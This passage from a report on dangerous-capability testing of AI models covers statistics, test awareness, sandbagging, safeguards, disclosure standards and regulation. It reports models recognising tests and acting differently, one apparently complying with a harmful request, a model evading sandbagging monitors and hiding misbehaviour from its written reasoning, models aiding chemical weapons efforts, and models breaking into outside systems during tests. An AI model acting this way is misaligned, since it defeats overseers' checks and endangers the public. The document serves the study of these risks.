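Suppose experts score plans from 0 to 10, and the scores have a standard deviation of two points. With 45 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups' averages is 2 × √(2/45), or about 0.42 points. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.83 points.

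A model that truly added 0.83 points would pass only half the time, because luck is as likely to lower the measured gain as to raise it. For an 80% chance of passing, the true gain has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, which brings it to about 1.2 points (2.8 × 0.42). The table shows how quickly the chance of detection falls for smaller gains.

| True gain | Chance of detecting it with 45 people per group | People per group needed for an 80% chance |
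|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 22% | about 250 |
| 1 point | 66% | about 63 |
| 1.5 points | 94% | about 28 |
| 2 points | over 99% | about 16 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Studies that count successes also need large effects to detect a difference reliably. If 20% of people succeed without the model, about 47% would have to succeed with it for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

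Researchers can deal with this by calculating the chance of detecting an effect before they start and publishing a margin of error with the result. If the study above found a gain of 0.3 points, the 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 1.1. That result would not be significant, but the true gain could still be a full point. CSIS accurately describes Active Site's laboratory trial as having found "no significant AI effect", but readers can easily take this to mean there was no effect.

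Even if none of 45 novices completed a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 6.4%. At that rate, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes (0.936⁴⁵).

### Models that recognise a test

Better methods and larger samples can reduce all these errors. They help less if the model behaves differently because it is in a test.

Some models now write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples from Astra at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. Because of these remarks and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

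Test awareness is mainly a problem for measures of propensity. A model may behave better in a test than it would with ordinary users. It may also behave worse if it treats the situation as unreal, and Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 apparently complied with a harmful request for that reason. Recognising a knowledge test does not lower a model's score unless the model also deliberately underperforms.

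Developers try to make their tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to its coding tool and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step, with another model simulating the tools' responses. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks. Serious actions that a user would object to were about half as common with Astra as with Sol. The gap was no smaller when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, so such remarks do not explain the improvement.

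A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic uses a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In a simulation set over months, an early version of Mythos 5.1 behaved well while supporting a lonely user. Nobody had mentioned grading, but according to the tool, the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise. Such translations can be wrong, but they suggest that counting only written remarks underestimates how often models recognise tests. Anthropic had already reported that the internal activity of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, could largely distinguish tests from real use, but had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects".

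### Underperforming on purpose

A model that does badly in a test on purpose is "sandbagging". This could make a dangerous model appear harmless. AISI has confirmed that some models can sandbag subtly when researchers tell them to. OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitors designed to detect sandbagging. Neither finding shows that a model would sandbag without instructions.

Searches for unprompted sandbagging have found none so far. AISI used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, though, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. Anthropic checked 800 records of Mythos 5.1's biological and hacking tests, and its automated grader rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging.

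If AISI's monitor caught every case of sandbagging, finding none in 2,700 would put the true rate below about 0.11%, with 95% confidence. But AISI says its monitors may miss some kinds of sandbagging and can fail to distinguish it from honest mistakes. In small models, programs that read internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only the model's text became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a more complex task with a larger model, both were less accurate. AISI has since compared ten detection methods in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*.

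Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on the model writing down what matters. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, and that Astra can do much more than they could without writing any reasoning. If later models continue this trend, a search that finds no sandbagging will be weaker evidence that there was none.

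## Why is a high score a reason for safeguards and not a success?

Developers have to decide how to release a model even when they are unsure what it can do. Unlike a high score on an ordinary benchmark, which shows that the developer's work succeeded, a high score on a test of a dangerous ability usually means the developer has more work to do before the model is ready for the public.

### From a score to a safeguard

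The developer compares the result with its capability threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, or the developer cannot rule that out, the developer adds safeguards. Testers then try to get past those safeguards, and the developer uses what they find to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

The words "cannot rule out" matter because a company that waited for proof of danger would leave a model unprotected while the evidence was unclear. A company that acts on doubt will sometimes put safeguards on a harmless model, but it can relax them later, whereas nobody can reverse a successful attack. Acting on doubt also gives the company a reason to test thoroughly, since a careless test cannot rule anything out. That reason disappears if the company is free to declare a careless test good enough.

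Results from tests of the safeguards can be hard to act on. If skilled testers need 40 hours to get one forbidden answer, for example, it may not be clear whether the safeguards are strong enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, call the existing evidence "a patchwork" and propose a "safety case", a complete argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to a low level. The developer in their example has testers attack the safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to evade them, and enters that estimate into a mathematical model of uplift. Effort is a useful measure because many people who would spend an afternoon on an attempt would not spend a month on it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to explore similar methods.

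### What would a ranking reward?

A public ranking of models by their ability to help with chemical weapons would encourage developers to raise their scores, even if none of them wanted a weapon, because engineers tend to improve whatever people measure and publish. Malicious users could also use the ranking to choose a model.

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI deliberately lowered a model's score on a test of hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it was releasing for anyone to download. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. By contrast, Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises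 the model's score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind the best model in its comparison.

Removing the attack material reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability only modestly. The released version is still far more capable than the previous model, Kimi K3, which solved only 33.3% of the tasks. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 much further, and practice at programming probably improved its hacking too, which would explain the limited effect. But the cut mattered for Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival downloadable model, scored 85.7% on the same test, and the cut took K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it.

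Rewarding low scores would encourage developers to make their models look less capable than they are. Suppose a government gave quick approval to any model that scored below 60% on a test of hazardous chemistry. A developer could get under the limit by testing for a day instead of two weeks, training the model to refuse questions like those in the test, or removing only the facts that the questions cover. Each method would lower the score but leave much of the danger. The rule would also penalize a competitor that worked hard to bring out its model's full ability. OpenAI's o3, which refused many questions and had a low average in SciHazard, would have done well under such a rule.

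Commercial pressure makes both problems worse. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI companies have little incentive to be honest about risks, given the money and power at stake. It also notes the suspicion that AI leaders exaggerate dangers to get regulation that suits them. Announcing that a model is dangerously capable can also advertise it. A company should therefore get no credit for its own finding, high or low, until others can see how it tested and what it did next.

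One alternative is to rank the safeguards. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often attempts to get help with chemical weapons get past a model's safeguards, so developers compete for the lowest rate. In its November 2026 reports, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps the test items private.

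A developer could still come first in this ranking by making its model refuse every question about chemistry. Readers therefore also need to know how often the model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. A developer would find it much harder to improve both measures just by making a model more cautious.

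### When are safeguards worth their cost?

Safeguards cost money, slow down releases and block some honest users. S is the total of these drawbacks, p is the chance that the dangerous ability is real, and H is the expected harm if it is real and the model has no safeguards. H already accounts for the possibility that nobody misuses the model. The safeguards would prevent a fraction r of H.

Without safeguards, the expected loss is pH. With them, it is S + p(1 − r)H, because the developer pays S whatever happens and some harm still gets through. The safeguards are worth having when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

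p > S/(rH)

Suppose the harm would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards (H = 100S) and the safeguards would prevent 80% of it (r = 0.8). The safeguards are then worth adding if the chance that the model has the ability is above 1/80, or 1.25%. A developer that put the chance at 2% would expect to lose 2S without safeguards and 1.4S with them, including their cost. It should add them even though it is 98% confident that the model does not have the ability.

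The same calculation also limits how far safeguards should go. Stronger ones that would raise r from 0.8 to 0.9 but cost another 3S would be worth adding only if p were above 3S/(0.1 × 100S), or 30%. Weak evidence is enough to justify basic safeguards but not very expensive additions.

The formula does not account for the fact that most of H would fall on the public, while much of S falls on the company and its customers. A company that counted only its own losses would use a much smaller H and might conclude that safeguards were not worthwhile. The formula also treats a small chance of a catastrophe as equivalent to a certain loss of the same average size. Many people would pay much more than that average loss to avoid mass deaths, and for them the minimum would be lower.

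None of the four quantities is known with any precision, either. Testers can estimate r only for the attacks they thought of, and p is a judgement that a company could adjust to get the answer it wanted. H depends on what other models already make possible. The formula also includes only two choices, but a developer could delay the release, restrict it to certain users or pay for better tests. Its main use is to show that a developer doesn't need to think a danger is likely before acting on it.

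### Decisions about real models

Anthropic followed this reasoning when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company had not determined whether the model needed AI Safety Level 3 protections but applied them anyway. Under Level 2, which had covered all its earlier models, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and defended against opportunistic theft. Level 3 added defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

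Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need Level 3 protections, but warned that later models might. It said it applied them to Opus 4 because results on its tests were improving. The company said that acting early would let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them, and that it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

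Two months later OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* reports that the High classification in biology and chemistry activated the safeguards for that level. OpenAI extended the precaution to the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 system card*. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. The missing evidence concerned a novice's ability to cause biological harm, so OpenAI activated the chemical protections because of a judgement about biology.

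By 2026 the uncertainty had moved to a higher threshold. The table shows Anthropic's judgements on its lower threshold (known chemical and biological weapons) and its upper one (new weapons) in three system cards from that year.

| Model | Date | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
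| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Reached | Not reached, with "some uncertainty" |

Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It kept the previous release's biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the public version.

The judgement about new weapons is harder to accept. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged it to be below the upper threshold. The two statements are compatible because a model reaches the threshold only if it could replace rare experts, which is more than helping a team that already has money. But Anthropic had reworded that threshold only weeks earlier. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older version concerned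 help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but Mythos 5 might well have reached the earlier threshold.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* criticises the evidence for Mythos 5.1. It points out that Anthropic's conclusion rests mostly on the model's failure to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance when people tested it. The newest automated test for the upper threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May. If the human testers did not bring out the model's full abilities, little other evidence supports the conclusion.

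These doubts matter less in practice because Anthropic strengthened its protections without concluding that the model had reached the upper threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that developers now make many real decisions when it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. It proposes adding warning levels between the existing thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. These levels would make decisions easier to predict and check. At present, outsiders can see that a company has acted cautiously but not what would have made it act sooner.

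Hacking ability has led to the most disruptive decision so far. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in its next leading model after GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI said had reached that level. OpenAI's new restrictions included encryption of the model's saved copies and stricter isolation. OpenAI also paused a large training run and did not restart it until 28 August. Customers did not see these measures as ordinary product features.

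### The main safeguards

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, groups current safeguards into five kinds. Developers can filter a model's training data, train the model to behave safely, monitor its use, control who has access, and test it before release. GovAI includes testing because the results help developers set the conditions of release and design the other safeguards. In practice, monitoring covers both automatic filters that block a request at once and investigations that find misuse later.

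Data filtering aims to stop a model from learning hazardous material. Moonshot's comparison of filtered and unfiltered versions suggests that filtering reduces an ability without removing it. Filtering is likely to work best on specialised facts that a model cannot easily work out from ordinary science. In chemistry, where harmless and sensitive knowledge are closely related, a broad filter would also remove material that students need.

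Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge without removing it. It works well on openly harmful requests but less well on ambiguous ones, where DualChem found that models recognised a risk but answered anyway. It may also fail to carry over to new settings. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some tests where the models operated a computer. According to Axios, they had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". This finding concerns propensity and safeguards, and does not establish that the help would have made a material difference to anyone. It does show that a model's behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to its behaviour when it can act.

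With Opus 4, Anthropic introduced filters, or classifiers, which are separate AI systems it trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless text about CBRN weapons. They are meant to block extended help with a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up. On Claude Fable 5, a request that sets off the biology filter goes to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer.

Some evidence from real use suggests that such filters limit what people can get. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about potentially dangerous work on a virus. The filters on the stronger models blocked the work, so all of it took place on the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models' help was mainly clerical. That is the company's own estimate,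 but the case illustrates how a safeguard can reduce uplift without stopping a project.

The report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Three involved viruses, two involved venoms or toxins, and none was a conventional chemical weapons case. Anthropic banned the accounts, though it does not claim that the scientists intended harm. In the two toxin cases, its stated reason was that they had used Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. The filters had let most of the toxin work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from known weapons, and these scientists were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

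Anthropic found these cases through monitoring, which can reveal patterns that don't show in any single message. The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Investigations like these can improve threat models, because they show who is trying to use a model and for what. They are less effective as protection, and in one case the operator of a banned service was back within days. The number of bans also says little about weapons, because the 11.4 million banned accounts that Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports for the first half of 2026 cover violations of every kind.

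The toxin cases led Anthropic to argue that a filter cannot separate harmful requests from beneficial research when the two look alike, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities. Anthropic already restricts Mythos in this way. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it, while everyone else uses Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

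So far, the case for vetting is based more on reasoning than on results. A filter can only check the text, whereas a person reviewing an application can ask about the applicant's institution, the project and its supervision. But the scientists in the September report appear to have been genuine researchers, some with state support, so checking qualifications alone would not have kept them out. Vetting could also favour large organisations over small colleges and teachers working alone.

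All these protections fail if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's Level 3 protections therefore included more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave its systems. Larger models take longer to copy under such a limit. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, and would take about 16 days to copy at one megabyte per second, which would give a security team time to notice.

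### How much do several layers add?

Developers combine safeguards because each has gaps. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this "defence-in-depth" and finds that combining measures in training, release and later monitoring strengthens protection. If three layers each stopped 80% of harmful requests and failed independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, would get through all three.

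In practice, layers seldom fail independently. A dangerous request that looks like ordinary research may get past the model's training, the filter and the investigators for the same reason. If all three layers missed exactly the same requests, 20% would still get through, as with one layer. The true figure lies between 20% and the figure for independent layers, so a developer has to test the layers together. Monitoring adds most when it uses information the other layers lack, such as a long series of failed attempts from one account. Monitoring also matters when interpreting Gray Swan's rates, because an attacker can try again unless someone notices and closes the account.

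The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises the same report, says safeguards against misuse have improved but "remain fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks". Safeguards are therefore probably better at stopping novices than at stopping the skilled groups that the upper thresholds focus on.

### Chemists and teachers who get refused

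Safeguards also get in the way of people with good reasons to ask. A toxicologist needs to know how poisons work, and a teacher preparing a safety lesson has to explain which mixtures are dangerous.

Complaints about refusals can be justified even when a filter seems accurate. If 10 in every million chemistry questions came from someone planning harm, a filter that caught 95% of those but also blocked 1% of honest questions would block nine or ten malicious questions and about 10,000 honest ones per million. More than 99.9% of the questions it blocked would be honest.

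Anthropic went much further than 1% with Claude Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company expected to frustrate legitimate users. It argues that the alternative was withholding the model from everyone for weeks or months. It also argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a blocked user only gets a weaker model's answer.

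That argument is reasonable for a short period, and Anthropic did narrow the filter. It rewrote the rules that define harmless questions, asked experts for comments and retrained the system. In August 2026 it reported that biology requests sent to the weaker model had fallen by about 85% in its tests. In the imaginary example, the same cut would reduce the number of honest questions blocked from 10,000 to 1,500.

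The update helps teachers more than professional scientists. Anthropic says it mainly helps with everyday health questions, clinical work and learning about biology. Requests about toxicology, virology and molecular design, the subjects closest to a chemist's work, still go to the weaker model, so the company concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's answer is vetted access, which could suit a pharmaceutical company well but does less for a chemist who has no institution to vouch for them.

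Refusals do have a downside, and S should include it in full. But the objection is weaker as an argument against all safeguards, because the downside depends heavily on what they block. Refusing to explain a textbook safety rule gives almost no protection, while restricting detailed help that a novice could not find elsewhere may give a good deal, and few teachers would need that help.

### When anyone can download the model

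A developer loses most of these choices once it publishes a model's weights. An "open-weight" model runs on the user's own computers, where the developer cannot see requests, add a filter or close an account. Forkast notes that users can quickly remove the safeguards built into such a model. The developer also cannot recall the copies, so it cannot correct a mistake later. The ability to make such corrections is much of the case for releasing a model under precautions and adjusting them.

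Data filtering is harder to undo, because a user can't bring out knowledge the model never learned, though someone with enough skill and computing power could still train the model on the missing material. Moonshot's approach therefore made sense for a downloadable model, even though it removed only part of the ability.

If users can remove most of an open-weight model's protection, r might fall from 0.8 to 0.1, and with H = 100S the minimum chance would rise from 1.25% to 10%. Below 10%, safeguards of that kind are no longer a good way to deal with the danger, but the model is no less dangerous, so the developer has to consider filtering the data more thoroughly, delaying the release or keeping the weights private. It has to decide before publication, so the tests matter more than they do for a model it can withdraw.

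Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it in detail and test ways of making it safer, and lets a university run it without sending its data to a company. The case for publishing is strongest for models well behind the leading ones, since they add little risk beyond what already exists, and weakest for the first downloadable model to reach a dangerous ability.

According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. AISI warned that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If chemistry follows a similar pattern, the safeguards on a closed model may keep a new ability from becoming widely available for only about half a year. That time is valuable if governments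 and suppliers use it, for instance to tighten controls on dangerous materials. In a brief on biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends measures across society to complement the technical ones.

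## Who runs the tests, and what do they publish?

Governments can prepare for a model's new ability only if they know about it, and at first only the model's developer can know. What everyone else learns depends on whom the developer gives access to the model and what it publishes.

### What each tester can see

Developers have by far the best access to their own models. They can test a model at every stage of training, switch off its safeguards, retrain it and, if it runs on their own computers, see how people use it after release. But they cannot examine a competitor's unreleased model, and they have a large financial stake in the results.

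Government institutes can compare models from competing developers. According to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute tests leading models before and after release, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. It can therefore judge the results against what the government knows about threats. AISI gives developers its findings so that they can strengthen their safeguards. The public waits longer for results, since AISI's first public overview covered two years of testing.

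The American counterpart is a centre at NIST. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has since been renamed CAISSI. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it leads federal assessments related to national security. A government centre can also draw on classified knowledge, which matters most for nuclear weapons. But The Next Web reports that the companies can withdraw from these agreements at any time, and that no statute requires them to have a model evaluated before release.

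Independent groups can run the same specialised tests on many companies' models and publish what they find, but they often get little time. SecureBio, for example, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. OpenAI switched off its biological filter for the tests, but the model still refused many of the longer tasks, so SecureBio could conclude little from those. Because the filter was off, SecureBio also could not tell how reliably the public version would refuse. SecureBio published its own report, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's account of the results.

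Such limits are common. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that restricted access, information and time can make outside tests less rigorous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), presenting the developers' view, says they may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the choice with the company under test.

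### The trouble with publishing a test

Suppose a magic theatre wants to prove that its chatbot does not know how the tricks work. If it publishes its test questions, visitors can judge whether they were hard enough. But the questions might hint at the secrets, and the next chatbot's developer could train it on the answers.

A developer's report can badly mislead readers if it leaves out how a test was run. OpenAI's o3 report gave the model and its predecessor, o1, the same score of 59% on a test of practical virology, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses this case to show why developers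 should explain any change to a test's usual method.

What a model's scores are compared with matters as much as how the tests are run. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that the model had improved on earlier Gemini models in chemical and biological tests, but it didn't include human experts' scores, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues added those scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

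Even a single company's reports may not be comparable. In an August update on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare its latest results directly with scores from earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and questions change. An apparent trend in published scores may therefore result from changes in the test.

Developers and testers have found several compromises. The simplest is to publish a summary score and keep the questions private, as AISI and Scale do with their chemistry sets. This protects the test but can make the score hard to interpret. Anthropic's report on Claude 4, for instance, gave no examples from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans. A partly blacked-out example can show how hard a question is without revealing its dangerous content.

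Another compromise is to share more detail with fewer readers. Developers who have signed the EU's Code of Practice send detailed reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish a summary only if a model may pose more risk than similar ones already on the European market, and only as far as publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk.

Finally, an outside reviewer can see the sensitive material and vouch for it publicly. This is probably the best arrangement for chemistry, where the most relevant questions are the least safe to publish. But readers then have to trust the reviewer instead of the company, so the reviewer must be independent and say what it saw.

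### STREAM, a checklist for test reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological question sets. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting a minimum requirement, a full point for meeting a fuller one, and nothing otherwise.

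Not every criterion applies to every test. For example, some concern human graders and others automatic ones, and a multiple-choice test needs neither. If 20 criteria apply to a test, and its report fully meets six and partly meets five, the report scores 6 + (5 × 0.5) = 8.5 out of 20.

The information must be in the developer's own report. A developer that uses a published test must include the experts' score, even if the test's designers have already published it. Developers may leave out sensitive details without losing points if they share them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body provides a statement about those details.

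STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could score well by fully describing a very poor test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe. The standard also does not fully cover red-teaming or human uplift studies, which often provide more important evidence.

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, all published before it. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Two of the three graders scored most tests separately, and all three settled disagreements together. The companies had a chance to comment.

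Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met in full by at least one. Reporting on individual tests met fewer. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve their reports considerably just by copying each other's best practices.

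No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a clear statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is perhaps the most serious, because a company that has not said which results would be concerning can explain away almost any score.

### What readers can check in Meta's report

*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta's May 2026 report on its programming model, illustrates STREAM's criteria in practice. The table lists some of what Meta discloses about its chemical and biological tests.

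| STREAM group | Example of a question in the group | What Meta discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Who might do what harm? | Two threat scenarios, and the kind of ability each test measures |
| Construction and grading | How did the developer score the answers? | Software that extracts badly formatted multiple-choice answers before scoring |
| Elicitation | How hard did testers try? | Settings, prompts and output limit; no retraining to remove safeguards |
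| Performance | How uncertain is the score? | Averages with 95% confidence intervals |
| Baseline | What is the score compared with? | Three capable downloadable models |
| Interpretation | What does the developer conclude? | Release is unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk |

Meta is unusually open about elicitation (how testers try to draw out a model's best performance), a weak point of the 2025 reports. It tried a range of instructions for each subject and reported the highest performance it found. On the written chemical and biological tests, Code World Model did best with no general instructions. Meta also lists the settings for all four models, each of which could produce up to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words) of output.

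Because anyone can download Code World Model, readers can run the public tests, including WMDP, with Meta's settings and check whether their scores fall within Meta's margins of error. Nobody outside the company that makes a closed model can do this for its unprotected version.

The tests closest to real harm are harder to check. Meta sorts its tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use abilities, and private tests of high-risk abilities. The public has no access to the last group, which is the most important. SecureBio could rerun one of the three high-risk tests because it designed that test and can download the model. Only Meta can rerun the other two, which it built.

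Readers can partly check whether refusals distorted Meta's comparison. One of the other models, gpt-oss, refused 3% to 4% of the questions in Meta's own two sets. If Meta marked those refusals as wrong, gpt-oss would look slightly weaker and Code World Model slightly stronger by comparison. That would work against Meta's reassuring finding that its model did no better than the others, so the refusals can't explain it.

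Meta's conclusion depends on that comparison. STREAM accepts other models as a baseline for a model that is not among the most advanced, although McCaslin and colleagues share the worry that such a baseline shifts. Neither Meta's introduction nor its summary of the chemical and biological results states what score would have changed its conclusion. STREAM also requires a forecast of how much users might improve a downloadable model over the next year or two, and neither section includes one.

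Chemistry again gets little attention, as WMDP is the only test on Meta's list that names the subject. Other companies have had similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies, reports that Anthropic did not evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risk. Anthropic's gap has since narrowed, as chemistry specialists assessed Mythos 5.1 for the company a year later.

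### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must obey the Act even if they have not signed the Code of Practice, which Meta had not done by January 2026.

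According to Apollo Research (2026), the Code requires tests to be scientifically rigorous, to draw out a model's abilities in a way that minimises the risk of it underperforming on purpose, and to include a safety margin for uncertainty. Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate a model, unless they can show it is similar to one that already complies or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

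American laws mostly require disclosure. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois goes further, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Its law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, but does not test what its models can do.

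The EU has the strongest enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). According to The Next Web, it can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

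The European Commission is entitled to much more access than most outside testers get. Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, it can ask for a model's weights, source code and every level of access that the company's own staff have. It can make the company turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with the company or another developer in at least the previous 12 months. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

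The Commission may struggle to use these powers fully. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers when those are not enough.

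### The first cases

The first serious use of the powers concerns testing. In October the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI, after its models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and to Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office found insufficient.

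Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the companies requests and was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

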